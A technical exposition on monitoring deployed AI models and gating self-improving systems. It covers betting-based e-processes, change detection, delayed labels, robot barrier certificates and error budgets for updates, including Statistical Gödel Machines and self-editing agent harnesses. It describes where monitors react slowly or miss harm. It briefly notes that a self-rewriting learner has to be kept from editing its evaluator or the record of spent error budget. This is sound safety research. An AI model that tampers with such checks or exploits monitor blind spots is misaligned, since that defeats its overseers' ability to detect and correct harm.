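A release test uses cases from before the release, but the cases or the model may change afterwards. To detect such drift, an operator needs a monitor, a test that keeps running after release and raises an alarm when the data show too much harm.

### The hypotheses change places

Whereas a release test treats the candidate as unsafe until the data show otherwise, a monitor assumes that the released model is safe until the data show harm. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, set out both tests as betting games. With a 5% harm limit, the monitor starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it after each case by

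$$1+\lambda(Z_i-0.05),$$

where $Z_i$ is 1 for a harm and 0 otherwise. Harms now raise the wealth and harmless cases lower it. If the expected harm, given the past, is at most 5% in every case, the wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, the level that triggers the alarm.

This error level limits the chance of a false alarm, rather than of a false certification as in a release test. It doesn't limit how often the monitor misses a harmful model. If the operator bets $\lambda=1.05$, which is best when the true harm rate is 10%, each harm doubles the wealth and each harmless case cuts it by about 5%. At a 10% rate, the alarm comes after about 145 cases on average. At a 6% rate, which is still over the limit, the wealth tends to shrink, and the alarm never comes in at least 79% of runs. Even with the best bet for a 6% rate, the alarm takes about 3,000 cases.

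The absence of an alarm does not certify that the model is safe, because the bet may be badly chosen or there may be too little data. An operator who wants evidence of safety can track both ends of a confidence sequence. An upper bound below 5% supports safety, a lower bound above 5% justifies an alarm, and anything else leaves the question open.

### The average so far

Under drift, a confidence sequence can still be valid, but it estimates the average risk over all cases so far. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) call this average the running risk in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. Betting intervals do not cover the running risk because they need a constant mean, but the empirical Bernstein mixture and the stitched boundary of Howard and colleagues do cover it.

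Suppose a model harms 2% of its first 5,000 cases and 10% of all later ones. After $n$ cases at the higher rate, the running average is

$$\frac{100+0.1n}{5000+n},$$

which reaches 5% at $n=3{,}000$. By then the model has harmed about 300 people since the change. A monitor also needs a margin for chance. With the one-sided stitched boundary at a 5% error level, the lower bound passes 5% only about 7,500 cases after the change, if the observed rates match the true ones.

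The example also shows why an operator can't keep the lowest upper bound found so far when the rate may change. At case 5,000, the stitched upper bound is 4.8%, which is correct for the average at that time. From about case 7,750, the running average is above 4.8%, so the old bound is too low for the current average even though no sample was misleading. By about case 12,000, the new lower bound is above the old upper bound, so the intersection of the intervals is empty. Each interval covers the average at its own sample size, so intersecting them makes sense only if all those averages are equal.

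### Restarting the test

The betting monitor tests a different claim, that the risk has not exceeded the limit in any case so far. In the example, this claim is false from case 5,001 onwards, but the monitor may still react slowly because it lost wealth during the safe period. With the constant bet of 1.05, the wealth after 5,000 cases at 2% is about $10^{-85}$, and the alarm comes about 9,600 cases after the change. Timans and colleagues likewise find that the worst-case delay grows with the length of the safe period.

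One remedy is to restart the wealth at 1 every 1,000 cases and give the $j$-th period an error level of $0.05/[j(j+1)]$. In the period that starts at case 5,001, the wealth must then reach 840, which takes about 330 cases at a 10% harm rate. If the change comes partway through a period, the delay can be about 1,100 cases.

A change detector starts a new test at every case, so one of the tests always begins at the moment of change. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), a review, describes this construction as one e-process for each possible change point. The false-alarm guarantee then applies to the average time to a false alarm. As Podkopaev and Ramdas explain, this average is at least $1/\delta$ cases if each test has error level $\delta$, which is only 20 cases when $\delta=0.05$. To guarantee an average of at least 100,000 cases between false alarms, a test must reach a wealth of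 100,000 before it raises an alarm, which takes roughly 550 cases at a 10% rate.

| Monitor | False-alarm guarantee | Cases from change to alarm | Harms in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stitched bound on the running average | At most 5% over the whole run | 7,500 | 750 |
| Betting test, never restarted | At most 5% over the whole run | 9,600 | 960 |
| Betting test, restarted every 1,000 cases | At most 5% over the whole run | 330 | 33 |
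| Betting test, started at every case | At least 100,000 cases on average | 550 | 55 |

The scheduled restart looks best here partly because it happens to coincide with the change. Its detection delay grows over time because later periods get smaller shares of the error level, while the change detector stays equally sensitive.

*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that the expected detection delay of its method depends inversely on the size of the increase in risk. An operator who doesn't know how large the increase will be can combine detectors tuned to several sizes. *E-detectors* (2022) gives explicit upper bounds on the worst-case average delay without assuming a particular family of distributions.

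A sliding window is another way to discard old data. The average over the last 1,000 cases passes 5% only 375 cases after the change, but it is too prone to false alarms to use on its own. For a safe model with a 4% harm rate, the window average is above 5% about one time in 20, so an operator who watches it continuously will soon see a false alarm.

Timans and colleagues use a window of recent cases to choose their monitor's bets, so it can bet nothing while those cases look safe and more when harms increase. They warn that short windows can increase false alarms. The 5% guarantee still holds if the window affects only the bets, because those still depend only on past data, but not if the monitor also drops old losses from its wealth.

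One experiment tested the monitor on satellite images with a 10% limit and a 10% error level. The classifier was trained on 11 years of images, and the monitor tracked it over the next five years as land use changed. An alarm based on the plain running average went off too early for some decision thresholds. Among the methods with a false-alarm guarantee, the betting monitor had the shortest delays.

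### Comparing a model with its own past

Sometimes an operator has no absolute limit and only wants to know whether a model has become worse. Podkopaev and Ramdas built their test for this purpose. It has three steps:

1. Before release, compute an upper confidence bound $U$ on the model's risk from labelled data.
2. Choose a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the largest increase in risk that is acceptable.
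3. After release, update a lower confidence sequence $L_t$ on the running risk, and raise an alarm when $L_t>U+\varepsilon$.

If the increase stays within the tolerance, a false alarm can happen only if at least one of the two bounds is wrong, so its probability is at most the sum of their error levels.

The tolerance lets the test ignore harmless changes, such as a hospital's patients becoming younger without the model making more mistakes. But the uncertainty in $U$ adds to the tolerance. In one simulation, the tolerance was 5 percentage points and 1,000 labelled cases left an uncertainty of about 2.5 points, so an increase of 6 points could go undetected indefinitely. The method also allows a fixed limit, which avoids this problem for a safety constraint.

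In an experiment on handwritten digits, the two researchers trained a network on clean images and then gave it distorted ones in batches of 50. They set the alarm to go off if the error rate rose by 10 points. Of the distortions they tried, only moving the digit within the image was consistently harmful, although it looks the mildest to a person. In a second experiment, they added three levels of fog to photographs, and only the thickest consistently set off the alarm. A detector that reacts to any change in the images could have raised alarms for the harmless distortions too.

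In both experiments, the distortion was present from the first monitored batch. The results therefore show that the test can separate harmful from harmless changes, but they do not measure how much longer detection takes when a harmful change follows a long safe period.

### When labels are late or missing

All these monitors require data on which cases ended in harm, so no choice of statistical test can shorten the part of the detection delay spent waiting for outcomes. If the model in the running example handles 1,000 cases a week and outcomes take 13 weeks, it handles another 13,000 people's cases before the first outcome from after the change is available. At a 10% harm rate, 1,300 of those people are harmed.

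*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) shows the effect of delayed labels with a simulated mental-health classifier. When labels arrived immediately, an alarm for a 5% drop in precision went off soon after the decline began. With realistic delays of months to years, it never went off within the simulation. Monitoring the inputs did not help, because the occasional alerts had no relation to the size of the drift.

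*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) calls the wait for labels a "blind period", during which operators depend on indirect evidence. They commonly estimate accuracy from the model's confidence, but this estimate is usually too high if the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) replaces the true errors with estimated ones and calibrates the alarm threshold to control false alarms. The method worked well in experiments even with imperfect error estimates, but an operator without labels cannot easily check whether the calibration still holds.

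A small random sample of true labels makes the problem easier. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines such a sample with labels from another model. Suppose a judge model marks 6% of 1,500 answers as wrong. Clinicians review another 100 answers and find 9 wrong, while the judge marks only 5 of them as wrong. The judge underestimates the error rate on the reviewed answers by 4 percentage points, so the combined estimate is $6\%+4\%=10\%$. As with the doubly robust score, an inaccurate judge makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it.

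Each step of the experiments supplied one true label and 15 unlabelled cases. On an image task, the running risk passed the tolerated level at step 600. The combined monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 for true labels alone, and a method without true labels never raised one. For a language model answering questions, the risk passed the level at step 280, and the alarms came at about step 500 for the combined monitor and 530 for true labels alone. Better judges led to earlier alarms, on average at step 450 with GPT-4.1 and 509 with a small 3-billion-parameter model. These times are for a lenient default setting, with a total false-alarm level of 25%.

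The correction works only if the labelled cases are representative of the unlabelled ones. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) describes settings where the model's decision affects which labels arrive. For example, a lender never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Importance weights can correct for this if every applicant has a known, nonzero chance of getting a loan.

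### Monitoring a safety certificate for a robot

A robot that could injure someone should be monitored with a quantity that can be measured before harm occurs, such as a barrier certificate. This is a function $B$ that assigns a nonnegative number to each state of the robot and at least 1 to every state outside the safe region. If the expected value of $B$ never increases from one step to the next, $B$ is a supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, a robot that starts at $B=0.02$ then has at most a 2% chance of ever leaving the safe region.

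Engineers often learn $B$ from simulations, so it may be wrong in the real world. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, test it while the robot moves. After each step, their monitor multiplies its wealth by

$$1+\lambda_t\big[B(x_{t+1})-B(x_t)\big],$$

where $x_t$ is the robot's state. Repeated increases in $B$ build up evidence against the certificate. The bet is at most $1/B(x_t)$.

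Engineers may update the policy or the barrier only between episodes, where an episode is one run of the robot. The wealth resets to 1 at the start of each episode. Each episode therefore tests one clear hypothesis, and a new barrier is tested on data collected after its training. An update during an episode could look like a failure. For example, if a retrained barrier assigned 0.3 to a state that the old one rated 0.1, this change alone would triple the wealth under the largest bet, even though the robot had not moved.

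The false-alarm guarantee also covers only one episode. With a 5% level and a valid certificate, an operator should expect up to five false alarms in 100 episodes. Cao and colleagues point out that a low alarm rate does not prove that the certificate is valid.

An alarm is evidence that the certificate is invalid, but it does not necessarily mean that the system is in danger. In one simulation, an added disturbance made a valid barrier invalid. The monitor raised an alarm in 47% of runs, but the system never left the safe region.

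They also tested a robot arm with faults such as rotated commands or a constant push. In 180 faulty runs, the arm left its safe region 83 times without an emergency stop and 19 times when an alarm triggered one. The arm completed 10 tasks with the stop and 12 without it, a small difference mainly because the faulty robot rarely succeeded anyway. The alarm used a threshold that starts low and rises during the episode, so that it could trigger early. Its guarantee allows false alarms in up to 27% of episodes, although no fault-free run caused one. With the standard threshold and a 10% error level, the arm left the safe region 40 times.

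Some of the remaining failures happened within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had enough evidence. Systems that can fail this quickly need an immediate physical safeguard, such as a limit on force or speed, in addition to a statistical monitor.

### Software releases at Netflix

The clearest evidence from a deployed system comes from ordinary software. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes how Netflix checks new versions of its apps. In a canary test, a small random group of users gets the new version while a control group keeps the old one. Developers had been rerunning fixed-sample tests to catch problems early, which caused false alarms. Netflix replaced the fixed-sample tests with ones based on confidence sequences.

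The new tests compare whole distributions, because a small rise in the average can hide a large one for users with slow connections. In one case, a new version increased the delay between pressing play and the video starting. The test detected this at the 1% level after about 65 seconds. The median delay had risen by between 11 and 255 milliseconds. In another, a bug stopped videos from playing on several types of device, and the test detected the drop in successful starts after 11 seconds. Lindon and colleagues estimate that the earlier method would have taken at least 30 minutes in both cases.

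These times depend on Netflix's heavy traffic and immediate outcomes. The published graphs omit the number of events for confidentiality, so the results do not show how many cases a hospital would need for a similar test.

Netflix also needed a way to end a test that finds no problem. Its developers choose a tolerance, and the test accepts the new version when an upper confidence bound on the difference between the two distributions falls below that tolerance. Acceptance establishes with high confidence that the difference is within the tolerance, which the absence of an alarm cannot do. However, with a 1% error level and a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the published formula requires about 14,500 observations in each group, even if the two samples look identical.

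The control group gives some protection against drift, because a busy evening affects both versions. However, the test for event counts assumes that the distribution of times between events stays constant. Lindon and colleagues consider this reasonable for short tests but doubtful for rarely used devices, whose tests can last long enough for viewing habits to change. *Design-Based Confidence Sequences* (Ham, Lindon and colleagues) instead estimates the average effect of a treatment so far, which allows the effect to vary. In a simulated example with a harmful messaging alert, its bounds would have let an analyst stop after about 210 steps.

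A comparison with a control group also can't reveal a harm that both versions share. If a change in users makes the old and new versions equally unsafe, the difference between them is zero, so the operator still needs a monitor with an absolute limit.

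## One error budget for a lifetime of updates

The operator has to repair the model when a monitor raises an alarm, and will want to improve it even without one. Either way, a new version replaces the old one, perhaps every month for years. The model can get worse over this time even if every version passes a sound test, because small losses that the tests permit can add up, and because the more tests are run, the more likely it is that at least one bad version passes by chance.

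### How small approved losses add up

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) addresses this problem for medical prediction software, such as a program that flags a suspected blocked artery on a brain scan. The US Food and Drug Administration had approved only "locked" algorithms and reviewed each update separately. In 2019 it proposed that a manufacturer could agree on a procedure with the agency in advance and then release any update that satisfied it. The proposal did not specify the procedure.

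The paper evaluates a diagnostic model by its sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) and its specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). An update is acceptable if it is better on at least one measure and no more than a set margin worse on the other. The margin is 5 percentage points in the simulations. It is allowed because requiring improvement on both measures would block many useful updates.

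Suppose an update lowers sensitivity by 2.5 points and raises specificity by 1.25, and the next update does the reverse. Each update is acceptable, but together they leave the model 1.25 points worse on both measures. After eight updates in this pattern, it is 5 points worse on both. Every test result was correct, because each update was within the margin of the version before it, so a stricter error level would not help.

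Drug researchers call this decline bio-creep. It can happen when each new drug is allowed to be slightly worse than the last one approved. Feng and colleagues think software is more prone to it than drugs are, because software is quick and easy to change. A manufacturer could cause it in good faith, for instance by using fewer input measurements to make a test cheaper.

### Which earlier version to compare with

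Feng and colleagues simulated several approval rules, with 50 runs for each scenario. In the first scenario, the proposed models declined gradually, as just described. In the second, they improved for 15 periods and then alternately got worse and better. In the third, the manufacturer retrained the same model on a growing dataset. The table gives sensitivity, and specificity behaved similarly.

| Approval rule | Gradual decline, at the end | Rise and fall, at the end | Growing dataset, average over the run |
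|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Approve everything | uninformative model | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Compare with the original | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| Compare with all approved versions | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |

The rule that compares each update with the latest approved version lost about 7 points to bio-creep in the first scenario. Comparing each update with the original instead prevents a fall far below the starting point but does not protect later gains. In the second scenario, this rule approved about 42 updates per run, many of them worse than the version they replaced, because almost every proposal was better than the original.

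The last rule, aACP-BAC, requires an update to be acceptable relative to every version approved so far. It tests the update against each version in order, starting with the oldest, and stops at the first failure. Each comparison can use the proposal's full error level because a bad update is approved only if it passes every comparison, including the first one it should fail. The chance of wrongly approving it is therefore no higher than the chance of wrongly passing that comparison.

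In the third scenario, aACP-BAC reached a sensitivity of 95.2% by the end of the run, almost the same as the 95.8% from approving every update. But it approved updates more cautiously and got there later, so its average sensitivity over the run was about 10 points lower. Patients who used the software in the meantime would have missed out on the better models.

### How the error allowance runs down

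Statisticians call this kind of problem online multiple testing. Hypotheses arrive one after another, and the tester must decide on each without knowing how many will follow. One common method, alpha-investing, treats the allowed error as wealth. Each test uses up some, and the tester can earn some back.

Under aACP-BAC, the error budget used by a test becomes available again once the test is old enough. In the simulations, the rule limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 periods. With one proposal per period and the budget split equally, each proposal gets an error level of about 1.25%. The limit applies to each window, not to the whole lifetime, so over 200 periods the rule allows an expected total of about 2.5 bad approvals.

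If the window never ends, spent wealth is never restored. The same 0.2 must cover every future proposal, so later proposals get ever smaller shares and even good ones become hard to approve. This problem is known as "alpha-death". Feng and colleagues avoid it with a finite window. They also suggest that human experts could review the software thoroughly every couple of years, while an automatic rule handles the updates in between.

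Drift causes a separate problem. In one simulation, each proposal was worse than the approved model on average but better at certain times. The rule approved some of these proposals, and average sensitivity over the run was 68.7%, compared with 71.2% without updates. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that these rules control the error rate only if the data follow one distribution over the entire period.

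### Statistical Gödel Machines

With a finite window, old errors drop out of the count, but their effects can last. If a learner trains each version from the last one it accepted, a bad acceptance affects every later version. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) therefore limits the probability of any false acceptance over the system's lifetime.

A Gödel machine, proposed by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2003, is a program that rewrites itself only after it has formally proved that the change is useful. Such proofs are hard to obtain for a model whose performance can only be measured on noisy data. The statistical version, SGM, asks for a test result instead. In the September 2026 revision, attempt $k$ works as follows:

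1. Search for a candidate by any method, and screen it on development data.
2. Freeze the candidate, the current version, the score and the testing rule.
3. Reserve a share $\alpha_k$ of the error budget before seeing any test data.
4. Run both versions on fresh cases and update an e-process after each case.
5. Adopt the candidate if the e-process reaches $1/\alpha_k$. Otherwise keep the current version. The share is spent in either case.

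These steps resemble the repaired version of Daedalus, but SGM compares the candidate with the current version instead of a fixed floor. Let $X_i$ be the candidate's score on case $i$ minus the current version's score, with both scores between 0 and 1. The e-process after $n$ cases is

$$E_n=\sum_j w_j\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1+\lambda_jX_i),$$

where the bets $\lambda_j$ lie between 0 and 1 and the weights $w_j$ add up to 1. If the candidate is no better than the current version, the expected value of each $X_i$ is at most zero, so Ville's inequality applies to $E_n$ as it does to the earlier betting tests.

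The learner must not be able to change the evaluator, access the test data early or edit the record of spent shares, and a restart must not reset $k$ to 1. SGM allows a system to rewrite itself, but Wu and colleagues assume that these parts are protected from it.

### Why the budget covers the whole run

Let $H_k$ be the event that candidate $k$ is no better than the version it would replace, and let $A_k$ be the event that the learner adopts it. A false acceptance is $H_k\cap A_k$. Let $\mathcal G_k$ be the record of everything that happens before the test data for attempt $k$ arrive. It includes $\alpha_k$ and both frozen versions, so given this record $H_k$ is either true or false, although nobody knows which.

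If $H_k$ is true, Ville's inequality says that the e-process reaches $1/\alpha_k$ with probability at most $\alpha_k$. If $H_k$ is false, adopting the candidate is not an error. In both cases

$$\Pr(H_k\cap A_k\mid\mathcal G_k)\le\alpha_k .$$

Averaging over all possible records and adding up the attempts gives

$$\Pr(\text{any false acceptance})\;\le\;\sum_{k\ge1}\Pr(H_k\cap A_k)\;\le\;\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{k\ge1}\alpha_k\Big]\;\le\;\delta .$$

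The attempts don't have to be independent. Both the search and the shares can depend on earlier results, as long as the shares never add up to more than $\delta$ in any run. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every adopted version is better than the one before it. This requires the score and the population of cases to stay the same throughout.

The schedule from the repaired loop, $\alpha_k=\delta/[k(k+1)]$, is one valid choice. Its first $k$ shares add up to $\delta k/(k+1)$. The table uses $\delta=0.05$. To show the schedule's downside, suppose only the candidate is right in 8% of cases, only the current version is right in 4%, and both are right or both are wrong in the rest. The candidate is then 4 percentage points more accurate, and the best constant bet is 1/3.

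| Attempt | Share $\alpha_k$ | Budget spent so far | E-process needed | Average cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 40 | 540 |
| 2 | 0.83% | 3.33% | 120 | 700 |
| 3 | 0.42% | 3.75% | 240 | 810 |
| 4 | 0.25% | 4% | 400 | 880 |
| 10 | 0.045% | 4.55% | 2,200 | 1,130 |

A stand-alone test at the 5% level would need about 440 cases. The table counts failed attempts too, so if the first three candidates fail, the fourth must reach a threshold of 400 even though the learner has adopted nothing. Careless proposals raise the evidence needed to approve later good ones, so SGM screens candidates before it opens a test.

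An operator who knows the maximum number of attempts can divide the budget evenly. With 40 attempts, each gets 0.125% and needs an e-process value of 800. An even split is stricter than the schedule in the table for the first five attempts and more lenient for the rest.

### What the budget adds in simulations

The first experiment tunes a numerical integration routine. The routine has one parameter with seven possible values, and its score is the share of 36 integrals it computes to within 0.001. Each round screens a new value against the current one using eight paired evaluations, each of which runs both values on one integral. If the new value looks better, the full method then tests it on up to 1,024 more pairs. Wu and colleagues ran 2,000 simulations of 40 rounds each.

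| Rule | Runs with a false acceptance | Final score | Paired evaluations per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Separate test at 5% for each update | 0 | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| SGM with a 5% lifetime budget | 0 | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| No updates | 0 | 47.2% | 0 |

SGM used 8.9 times as many evaluations as screening, and its final score was 1.8 points higher. Screening achieved most of the improvement over the starting point, despite its many errors. With a stricter accuracy requirement of 0.0001, screening made no errors and reached the same final score as SGM, so SGM's extra evaluations did not improve the result.

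Separate tests at the 5% level did as well as SGM and used fewer resources. The experiment therefore supports testing candidates on fresh data, but it gives no evidence that a lifetime error budget is better than a fixed level for each test.

In a second, harder set of simulations, about 30% of the proposals had no effect, and the others were slightly helpful, clearly helpful or harmful. Across four settings, separate tests at the 5% level led to a false acceptance in 3.35% to 3.95% of runs, compared with 0.15% to 0.20% for SGM.

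Separate 5% tests kept the error below 5% over 40 rounds because, on average, just under four candidates with no effect got through the screening per run, and each passed its test only about 1% of the time. That rate was so low because the simulation checked the e-process only after 32, 128 and 512 cases and always bet 0.2. In a run of 1,000 rounds with the same mix of proposals, the chance of at least one false acceptance would rise to about 63% with separate tests, while SGM's would stay below 5%.

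Nearly all of these errors were harmless, however. Under SGM's definition, accepting an update with no effect is a false acceptance, and such acceptances account for at least 98.7% of the difference between the two methods. In each setting, separate testing accepted a harmful update in at most one of the 2,000 runs.

SGM's protection made it miss many more useful updates when the improvements were small. In these simulations, each paired result is either +1 or −1, and a candidate's gain is its average result. When the largest available gain was 0.25, SGM accepted 5.0 useful updates per run, compared with 5.4 for separate tests. When it was 0.10, SGM accepted 0.32, compared with 1.30, and ended with about a quarter as much total improvement.

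Part of this loss comes from the size of the bet. For results of +1 or −1, the best bet equals the gain, so a bet of 0.2 is twice the best size for a gain of 0.10, and the logarithm of the wealth does not grow on average. By the tenth attempt, SGM detected a gain of 0.10 only 4.6% of the time. A better bet could not raise this above 14.6%, the limit for any test at that error level with 512 cases. Even with the best bet, the test would need about 1,540 cases on average. An operator who uses a shrinking schedule should therefore plan to collect more data for later attempts.

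### An image classifier that trains from its own updates

Wu and colleagues also tried the procedure on a neural network that sorts photographs into 100 categories. In each of two rounds, they trained three copies of the current version for 20 more epochs (passes through the training data), each at a different learning rate, with one keeping the current rate as a control. They picked the copy that did best on development images and compared it with the current version on 25,000 random draws from a separate pool of 49,968 images.

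Both decisions used a fixed-sample test instead of an e-process. If the two versions are equally accurate, each should be correct on about half of the images that only one of them gets right. An exact binomial test checks whether the candidate's share of those images is too large to be due to chance.

In the first round, the candidate alone was right on 3,941 draws and its parent alone on 954, a gain of 11.9 percentage points. The candidate easily passed at the 2.5% level and became the current version. The second candidate was trained from it and looked 0.4 points better on the development images. On the test draws, the second candidate alone was right 401 times and its parent alone 405 times, so it failed at the 0.83% level and would also have failed at 5%.

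A final check on 12,804 unused images supported both decisions. The first update raised accuracy from 65.4% to 77.4%, while the rejected candidate was only 0.04 points better than its parent. The control copy from the first round reached 68.8%, so most of the gain came from the new learning rate and the rest from longer training.

The two decisions show a learner adopting an update, training from it and then rejecting the next candidate, but they are too few to show whether an error budget works over a long run. An earlier 40-round ImageNet run adopted changes at rounds 6 and 21. Wu and colleagues now treat that run as exploratory because the surviving records do not establish that those changes passed a valid test. When they recalculated a standard lower bound for the second change under plausible assumptions, it was below zero.

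Both rounds drew test images from the same pool. This is valid because each round made new random draws after freezing its candidate. But the guarantee covers only accuracy on that pool, and the search could overfit the pool over many rounds.

### Agents that edit their own harness

A language-model agent can also change without training. Its harness consists of the prompts, tools, step limits and other code around the model, and some agents now rewrite their own harness. Many systems select these edits by measured performance alone. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) warns that edits chosen this way can overfit or make the agent lose earlier abilities.

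*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) adds a statistical gate based on SGM. The gate runs the old and new harnesses on the same tasks and computes a lower confidence bound on the gain. Because an edit may change what the agent encounters in use, the gate subtracts a penalty for the difference between the two sets of rewards. It accepts the edit if the result is no lower than a small negative tolerance.

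With that tolerance, the gate only tests whether an edit is "not much worse than the current version", which allows bio-creep. With a tolerance of one point, 20 accepted edits could lower performance by 20 points without a single statistical error. SGM's own rule avoids this by requiring a strict improvement.

Sengupta also replaces SGM's original spending schedule, which required a maximum number of attempts. The new shares are proportional to $1/[k\ln^2(k+1)]$ and must be divided by 3.39 to add up to the full budget. An obvious version that divides by 2 would spend 1.69 times the budget, so a stated 5% limit would actually be about 8.5%.

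The experiments used 52 software bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a public set of real coding problems. Run without the gate, the full system solved 34 of them with GPT-5.5, compared with 29 for a control that had the same scaffolding but none of the learning algorithms. Sengupta left the gate out because a round with it took about 90 minutes, while everything else together took about 7.

In the one run that used the gate alone, the gate accepted no edits, so the agent stayed in the control configuration. It still solved 36 bugs instead of 29, a difference Sengupta attributes to chance. If identical configurations can differ by seven bugs, one run is not enough to establish the full system's gain of five. The experiments also provide no evidence about the quality of accepted edits, since there were none. Sengupta says the combined system has not been proved safe.

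Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, first released as *Safe harness self-evolution*, address the danger that an edit fixes some failures and breaks things that used to work. Their rule has two gates. The edit must gain enough on tasks that the agent currently fails, and it must not change performance much on tasks where the agent succeeds. If $\tau$ is the required contribution from the failed tasks, $d$ is the largest allowed average change on the successful ones and $\hat Z$ is the estimated failure rate, the guaranteed overall gain is

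$$\Delta=\tau-\varepsilon_L-(1-\hat Z+\varepsilon_Z)(d+\varepsilon_D),$$

where the three $\varepsilon$ terms allow for errors in the estimates. The rule accepts an edit only if $\Delta$ is positive.

Suppose an agent fails 30% of its tasks. The rule requires fixes to add at least 6 points to overall performance and allows an average change of up to 4 points on the other 70% of tasks. If all those changes were losses, they would lower overall performance by 2.8 points, leaving a gain of at least 3.2. Allowing one point of error in each estimate, including the failure rate, reduces the guaranteed gain to 1.45 points.

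The rule counts any change on successful tasks as a possible loss, so it may reject an edit that improves them. Cai and colleagues also propose a version that measures the losses directly. The rule's caution allows a stronger guarantee than SGM's. If the error probabilities of all the steps add up to at most 5%, with 95% probability the total improvement is at least the sum of the guaranteed gains. If the mix of tasks changes over time, the operator must subtract an allowance for that drift.

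### Better than the last version or within a limit

Testing a candidate against the current version does not show that the candidate meets a safety constraint. If the harm limit is 5%, a candidate that harms 7% of cases is unsafe even if the current version harms 8%, and one that harms 4% is within the limit even if the current version harms only 2%.

A series of strict improvements keeps a system safe if the score is the harm rate and the first version was already within the limit. The total error budget must then include the error probability of the first safety test as well as the budget for the updates. But most learners optimise something else, such as accuracy, and a more accurate version may also do more harm. Each candidate then needs two tests, one for improvement and one for safety. If the learner adopts a candidate only when both e-processes reach $1/\alpha_k$, the two tests can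 each use the full $\alpha_k$, as with two constraints on a single candidate.

The two tests can require very different numbers of cases. Showing that a model with a 2% harm rate is below a 5% limit takes about 250 cases on average with a well-chosen bet at the 5% error level. If a new version lowers the rate to 1.9%, by avoiding harm in 0.3% of cases and causing new harm in 0.2%, showing that it is better than the old one takes about 30,000 cases. As a system improves, further gains tend to get smaller and harder to certify, while its distance from the limit grows.

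An absolute limit also restricts bio-creep without preventing it, just as Daedalus can replace a good policy with a worse one that is still above its floor. An operator who wants to keep earlier gains must also compare each new version with past ones, including the best of them. If the operator only has to meet the limit, testing against the current version is unnecessary.

### Any error or a share of errors

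SGM limits the familywise error rate, the probability of any false acceptance. The main alternative is to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of acceptances that are false. If a company releases 100 updates and 5 are bad, the share is 5%, which may be within the company's target. SGM's limit is much stricter because it is meant to prevent even the first bad update.

The share is never more than 1 and is zero in every run without an error, so limiting the probability of any error to 5% also limits the expected share to 5%, but the reverse does not hold.

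Limiting bad approvals as a share of successful updates lets the error budget grow as successes accumulate. Feng and colleagues' second rule, aACP-BABR, adds one to the expected number of benchmarks and limits the expected number of bad approvals to 20% of that total. A benchmark is an approved version that has proved strictly better than the previous benchmark. If a manufacturer expects to produce four benchmarks within the window, the rule allows one bad approval on average.

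The rule counts benchmarks instead of approvals because approvals are easy to inflate. If approvals counted, a manufacturer could earn more error allowance by alternating between two versions that are each acceptable relative to the other. In the simulations, the extra allowance from the rule made little difference. When proposals improved quickly, the rule approved 3.02 updates per run, compared with 2.98 for aACP-BAC.

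The share of updates that are unsafe can also be a poor measure of harm. Suppose a hospital adopts 20 updates in a year and one, or 5%, is unsafe. If that update stays in use for six months, about half of the year's patients are exposed to it. Controlling the share makes sense when a bad update does little damage and the operator can quickly find and reverse it, as with a small loss of accuracy in a search engine. When a single bad update could injure people before anyone notices, it is better to limit the probability of any error.

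## Whether a finite error budget brings improvement to a stop

A gate that limits the probability of making even one error over a system's lifetime has to test later candidates at stricter levels, which makes good candidates harder to approve. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, argues that under the usual schedules for dividing the error budget, such a gate accepts only a finite expected number of changes, and that formal verification avoids this limit.

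### The two conditions

Suppose a system proposes one change to itself after another. Write $f_n$ for the probability that the gate accepts the $n$-th change if it is unsafe, and $t_n$ for the probability that it accepts the change if it is safe. Scrivens requires

$$\sum_n f_n<\infty\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_n t_n=\infty .$$

The first condition leaves a positive probability that the gate never accepts an unsafe change. The second means that the system keeps accepting safe changes indefinitely. Every safe change counts toward the second condition, even one that improves nothing.

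The gate sees some measurement $x$ of each change and accepts if $x$ falls in a region $A$. Let $P^+$ be the distribution of measurements for safe changes, $P^-$ the distribution for unsafe ones, and $L(x)$ the ratio of their densities. Then $t=\int_A L\,dP^-$, and Hölder's inequality gives, for any $a>1$,

$$t\;\le\;\Big(\int L^a\,dP^-\Big)^{1/a}P^-(A)^{1-1/a}\;=\;C f^{\beta},\qquad \beta=1-\frac1a .$$

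The constant $C$ depends on how well the measurement separates safe from unsafe changes, and the gate cannot alter it.

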